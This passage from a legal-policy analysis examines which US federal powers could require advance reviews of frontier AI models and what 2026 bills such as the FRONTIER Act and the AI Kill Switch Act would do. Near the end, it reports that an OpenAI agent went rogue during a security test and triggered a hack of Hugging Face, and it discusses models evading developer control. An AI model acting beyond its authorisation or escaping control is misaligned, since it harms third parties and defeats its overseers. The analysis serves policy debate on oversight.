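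The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) applied similar reasoning to emergency powers. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains that the six justices who rejected the IEEPA tariffs disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. They refused to make an exception for emergencies and noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reject the tariffs.

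The three dissenters, Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, had joined the majority in *West Virginia*. They would have made an exception for foreign affairs, which would give an export rule better odds but would not obviously help an agency that regulates what Americans build and sell at home. A purely domestic review would therefore face six justices who have used the major questions doctrine against domestic rules, and three others who might reject the review on an ordinary reading of the statute.

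Agencies have also lost an advantage in ordinary cases. For 40 years courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now interpret statutes themselves, though they may give weight to a reading that an agency has held consistently since the beginning. Commerce's reading would get little of that weight if it reversed its old advice that software used over the internet is a service and not an export.

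Moloney (2025) worries about the effect of this "rollback of agency power" on the bureau that runs export controls, which relies on broad terms such as "national security". The danger may be smaller than it looks, because *Loper Bright* rested on the APA and the export statute excludes that part of the APA. The decision is a bigger threat to rules under IEEPA or the Defense Production Act.

The unpassed Remote Access Security Act would help a developer even less in an ultra vires case than in a major questions case. In *Changji* the mill's owner also relied on a pending bill, and Katsas gave it no weight because an unpassed bill can't create a clear prohibition.

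### The national security reply

Government lawyers would probably start with *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, was exposing American agents abroad, and the Secretary of State revoked his passport. The passport law did not mention revocation on those grounds, yet the Supreme Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two. Officials had rarely used the power, but that did not matter because they had openly claimed it for years. Judge Millett relied on *Agee* in the FedEx case to give Commerce extra deference under the export statute.

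The tariff decision does not rule out this reply. Roberts accepted that Congress may want presidents to have broad authority in many national security matters, and based his answer on the Constitution giving the tariff power to Congress alone. IEEPA also lets presidents prohibit exports, and they have often done so. A rule that stopped a foreign military from getting a model with strong hacking skills would be close to the traditional purpose of export law. The statute's goals include preventing the disruption of critical infrastructure.

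The reply gets weaker as the review gets broader. *Agee* was about one man's conduct abroad, and officials had claimed the passport power for a long time before they used it on him. But nobody had claimed a general power to review AI models under export law before 2026. The Supreme Court also struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which he had justified on national security grounds.

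Even a developer with a good case may not get relief from a court in time. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, it accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The panel ruled on the designation itself more than five months later, longer than the gap between many frontier model releases.

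A win may also help only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges probably can't issue injunctions that protect people outside the case, but it left open whether they can still cancel an entire rule under the APA. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion had asked its judge to cancel the June order for everyone. Because the export statute excludes the APA, a judge might have restored access for Legion alone.

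The table assumes that each challenger can show a concrete injury.

| Hook | Who could sue? | On what ground? | What could a court order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA study of a lease or permit | People near the site who commented | The study is missing or inadequate | A corrected study, usually while the approval stays in effect |
| Review clause in a grant or lease | The recipient or tenant | The agency lacked power to add the clause, or the clause restricts speech | An end to the clause |
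| Government purchasing | Contractors and losing bidders | The clause exceeds the Procurement Act, or the agency ignored its own bidding terms | A block on the clause or the award |
| Cloud rule under IEEPA | Cloud providers and their customers | There is no foreign threat, or the rule restricts informational materials | Cancellation of the rule |
| Export licence | Developers and their customers | Commerce violated a clear prohibition or the Constitution | An injunction, perhaps only for whoever sued |
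| Defense Production Act | Companies that receive a demand or order | The demand exceeds the Act, or Commerce skipped the comment rules | Cancellation of the rule or a block on the order |
| Voluntary access | Developers that officials threaten | The threat suppresses speech or misuses another power | An end to the threat, but not a better review |

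## Combining existing powers or creating a trigger by statute

A court usually considers one power at a time, but a president who wanted advance reviews could use several at once. The effect would depend on the developer, because each power covers a different kind of contact with the government.

### Three developers

Suppose three American companies, with invented names, each plan to train a model of the same size and ability.

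Alder sells access to its models, including to federal agencies, and employs many foreign engineers. It trains the models in its own data centres. It needs an Army Corps permit to fill a corner of a wetland for its newest data centre.

Birch has no federal business. It employs a few foreign engineers, publishes its weights for anyone to download, and rents chips from a cloud company that also sells to the Pentagon.

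Cedar sells an older model to private customers but reserves its strongest one for its staff, who use it to write software and do research. It owns its chips, builds on dry private land, and gives only citizens and permanent residents access to the strongest model.

None of the three takes research grants or leases federal land, and none is currently required to give the government a study of its model. The table assumes a determined president who uses every power for which there is a respectable legal argument. Using those powers would require new orders and rules, but no new statute.

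| Power | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA | Before filling the wetland, and only for the site | No | No |
| Purchasing clause | Before an agency receives the model | No | No |
| Clause in cloud providers' federal contracts | No | Before training | No |
| Emergency powers (IEEPA) | Before foreign sales | Probably not | No |
| Export licence | Before foreign staff see the weights or training code | The same, until publication | No |
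| Defense Production Act report | Before training | Before training | Before training |
| Voluntary access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Not under the current framework | Not without a planned release |
| What officials still could not hold up | Release to private customers in the United States | Publication of the weights | Training and internal use |

Six of the seven powers apply to Alder, three to Birch and one to Cedar, although their models are equally capable. Alder might have to answer questions about the same model from the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the agency buying it, while Cedar would only fill in a questionnaire.

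Even the export entry for Birch is doubtful. The export rules exempt software and technology that result from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish, and Birch would surely claim that exemption.

Officials also couldn't freely use one power to make up for the limits of another. Commerce might learn from a report under the Defense Production Act that Cedar was about to train something alarming, but the section that authorises the report gives no power to stop the training. Export law lets Commerce refuse licences, but Cedar isn't exporting anything. If Commerce refused licences for Alder's foreign engineers because Alder's study barely covered job losses, Alder could argue that the refusal had nothing to do with the purposes of export law. An executive order could save work by letting a developer send a single study to every agency, but each agency would still need its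 own legal ground for acting on it.

Alder could also escape most of these powers by selling agencies only its previous model, as Cedar does. That would leave little besides the reporting duty, which a new president can revoke and Congress may let lapse.

### LawAI's ranking two years on

In a 2024 memo, LawAI ranked existing legal authorities by their likely usefulness for tracking and licensing frontier AI. It put the Defense Production Act first, followed by export controls, IEEPA, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. It gave lower ranks to the president's emergency powers over communications, the screening of foreign investment, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and several laws on biological and chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens. The memo's summary of promising and less promising authorities does not include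 NEPA.

The comparison of the three developers supports ranking the Defense Production Act first, because only that act covers Cedar. However, the reporting duty in force when LawAI wrote has since ended. LawAI also expected the government to use export controls in new ways in the near future, and it did so in the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

IEEPA looks too high on the list if the goal is an advance study. It covers only Alder's foreign sales, and the exception for informational materials makes even that use legally risky. The Federal Trade Commission is also too high, because it mostly acts after a company has misled someone. Government purchasing would rank higher, because a clause requiring a study of the model an agency is buying is among the least likely of these measures to lose in court. However, LawAI was not ranking legal safety. It gave no odds on lawsuits because the results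 would depend too much on the details, and it deliberately included some doubtful authorities to be thorough.

LawAI concluded that a robust licensing system "would almost certainly require new legislation". A duty to study might not require it, depending on the developer. Existing powers could probably produce a decent study for Alder. They might produce one for Birch that officials could not act on, and would produce only survey answers for Cedar. Anyone mainly worried about published weights or internal use therefore needs a statute even for a duty to study.

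### What Congress can do directly

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, so Congress can regulate a company that has no federal grant, permit or contract. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on cannabis even as it applied to plants that patients grew at home and nobody sold, reasoning that home growing, taken as a whole, could affect the national market. Cedar might object that its model never leaves the building, but it has a weaker case than the patients did because it buys chips from other states and uses the model to make products it sells.

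The Court has limited the commerce power. It struck down a ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity, and in 2012 five justices agreed that the power does not let Congress make people buy health insurance. Neither ruling would help a company that has chosen to spend billions of dollars training a model. A clear statute would also satisfy the major questions doctrine, but Birch could still argue under the First Amendment that having to wait before publishing its weights is a prior restraint.

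Congress could put the duty on the developer or create an approval that the developer must get. The Toxic Substances Control Act has done both. From 1976, a company generally had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new chemical, and could start if the agency did nothing. Since a 2016 amendment, the agency has had to reach a decision about the chemical's risks before production can begin.

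An approval of that kind for AI would be the federal decision that private training otherwise lacks. NEPA might then apply to the approval, depending on the new exclusions in the 2026 act, but the NEPA study would cover electricity and cooling water. So Congress would have to put the questions about hacking and pathogens into the licensing law itself. It could also declare that the licensing review replaces a NEPA document, much as it exempted Clean Air Act decisions in 1974. The official who grants the approval would need discretion to refuse it, which the official who issues mineral patents does not have.

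A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2023–24 would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and rented computing. The main 2026 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), partly resembles a licensing law. It would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. But the statement would contain only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill does not explicitly give officials the power to reject it because of what a model can do.

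### Who would have to do what under the 2026 proposals

| Proposal | Who is covered? | What starts the duty? | Who decides? | Can it block a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for larger companies | Release, for a public report; company size, for most other duties | Commerce | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
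| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Company size and safety incidents | Commerce | No approval before release | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the most powerful systems | Having such a system; loss of control, for an order | Homeland Security | Yes, by ordering a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier labs | Risky training, and using a much stronger model to build the next | The government | Yes, including training | Proposal, November 2026 |

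Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Its frontier provisions rely on disclosure and audits, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, and could face penalties and injunctions if they didn't, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would also give CAISI a statutory basis.

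Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers much of the same ground. It is H.R. 9925 and had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text prepared for introduction prints the computing threshold as "10✖26". Read literally, that is 260 operations, which is so low that Congress would want to correct it.

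The size tests matter more. A developer counts as "large" if, over the past three years, it both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as "very large" if it both had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

Suppose that over three years Alder earned $30 billion and spent $50 billion on AI, Cedar earned $3 billion and spent $12 billion, and Birch earned $40 million and spent $2 billion.

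Alder is very large, so it would have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, to report on its safety practices at least every six months. The reports would cover the models Alder uses internally as well as the ones it sells.

Cedar counts only as "large" because its revenue is below $5 billion. It would still have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and normally send Commerce a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal models. This is far more than the government could get from Cedar under existing powers. But Commerce would receive the summaries on a schedule, so Cedar could start using a new model before reporting its risks.

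Birch is neither, although it has spent $2 billion. Its main duty before release would be to publish a report on the model. The report must include any assessments of catastrophic risk made under Birch's safety framework, but a developer of Birch's size isn't required to have one. Birch could describe the model's languages and intended uses, say very little about its dangers, and then publish weights that nobody can take back. A company with no revenue that kept a powerful model to itself would have even fewer duties, since it would have no release to report on. It would still have to report serious incidents, and Commerce could issue an emergency order against it.

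A developer may also publish the report "concurrently with" release, possibly in the same minute, which would leave outsiders no time to comment first. The bill doesn't require a comparison of alternatives either. The part closest to NEPA's method is the safety framework, in which a large developer must explain how its risk assessments inform its own decisions about whether to release a model or use it internally.

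The American Action Forum points out that developers keep changing models after release, which makes it hard to say when development has ended. This is a problem for any system that separates development from use, as the draft does. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by requiring a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, which can include publishing the weights of a model it had only rented out before.

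### How each proposal would stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

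The Secretary would start with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. Commerce would have to show the developer the information behind the order, prove that adequate evidence supported it, and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

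This is a big improvement on the June letter to Anthropic, which had no end date and gave no reasons. But until the final order came, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar episode under the bill could also be over before a judge considered the evidence.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export letter for that purpose, though it might still send a letter about foreign military intelligence and deny that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason. A purchasing contract could probably still include an ordinary study clause, which doesn't depend on an imminent danger, but probably not a clause that holds back a release because of one.

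The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to do so, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that officials could step in when a model carried out a risky action its developer had not intended. The sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI said that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

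This power would take effect after something had gone wrong, so it is an emergency measure rather than a review. Birch can't switch off copies of its models that other people have downloaded, so a strict reading of the duty would stop it from publishing its most powerful ones. If Congress passed both bills, a court might have to decide whether a Homeland Security order was valid, because the FRONTIER Act reserves emergency orders to Commerce.

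Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His outline would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. It also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Of these four proposals, this one deals most directly with Cedar, because internal use, not a sale, would trigger the waiting period.

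Senators have also considered letting the federal government block unsafe models. In September 2026, negotiators wanted a bill to include this power and a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### The risk of waiting for Congress

None of these proposals appears to have become law. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and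 a president opposed to regulation.

The December permitting law shows that Congress can pass a bipartisan bill, but that law narrows reviews. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026), the chairman blames "red tape and frivolous litigation" for holding up infrastructure. An AI bill openly modelled on NEPA would have to overcome opposition from people who think NEPA was a mistake.

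If Congress passed a bill, its requirements would still take time to apply. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until the end of June to write its main rules, and large developers would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks. If Commerce licensed the first verification organisation in July 2027, the very large developers could wait until July 2028 to hire one. Several generations of models could come out in the 18 months between the Act becoming law and that deadline.

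The deadlines may also be optimistic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a single line in the definitions creates the official who must write all these rules. The bill lets Commerce charge fees only to cover the cost of the register of developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that "do not yet exist".

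That last objection applies equally to existing powers, since a purchasing clause or an export licence would need the same tests. It is a reason to fund the testing early and to let officials revise the methods. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), joined by Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others, argues for acting anyway. The group says voluntary transparency will keep falling short without binding standards, and asks that models be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". A president can use the existing powers on Alder while Congress is still debating Cedar.

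### Whether a statute would protect the largest companies

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable when a market leader asks for regulation. But the cost of a study would not by itself keep many competitors out. A $5 million study would be 0.01% of what Alder spent over three years and 0.25% of what Birch spent, a share 25 times larger but still small.

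A long wait would hurt Birch more than Alder, which could sell its existing models in the meantime. At Birch's average rate of spending, 90 days would cost it about $160 million if it had to keep paying for staff and chips.

The FRONTIER Act puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies. That protects newcomers, but it lets Birch publish a powerful model with almost no assessment. Spending would be a better test than revenue, because a company can spend heavily on a dangerous model long before it earns anything. Maldonado would exempt academic researchers and small companies, but argues that any required evaluation of open weights should come before publication. A statute could do both if the exemption depended on the model as well as the company.

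The computing threshold has a similar weakness, because Commerce could raise it by regulation but not lower it. If better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

### Misuse of a veto

The government could use a power to stop dangerous models to punish developers, and Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic makes that risk more than theoretical. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge of AI security and could overrule that official's advice on an emergency order. A hostile Secretary could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before having to issue a final order that a court could review.

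Officials already stop models without such a statute, but Maldonado argues that Congress should replace "ad-hoc ultimatum" with clear thresholds and remedies proportionate to the danger. In the Anthropic case, that could have meant telling the company about the flaw in confidence and setting a deadline for a fix. Before officials restrict a closed American model, Maldonado would also require them to show that open or foreign models can't already do the same thing. This rule seems sensible for an order about one model's hacking skills, but it would be harder to apply to a model that was dangerous because its developer could not control it.

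On balance, a statute like the FRONTIER Act would probably leave less room for abuse, because it would require written reasons and close off some existing routes. Such a statute would be safer still if a judge could review a provisional order within days.

Congress could also require a wait without giving officials a veto. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials who want to block the merger generally have to persuade a court. Similarly, an AI law could require a developer to file its study and wait a standard period before training. The government would have to go to court to extend the wait. Judges would have to decide quickly on technical and sometimes secret evidence. But the requirement would apply to Cedar as well as Alder, and an official with a grudge could not extend the wait alone.
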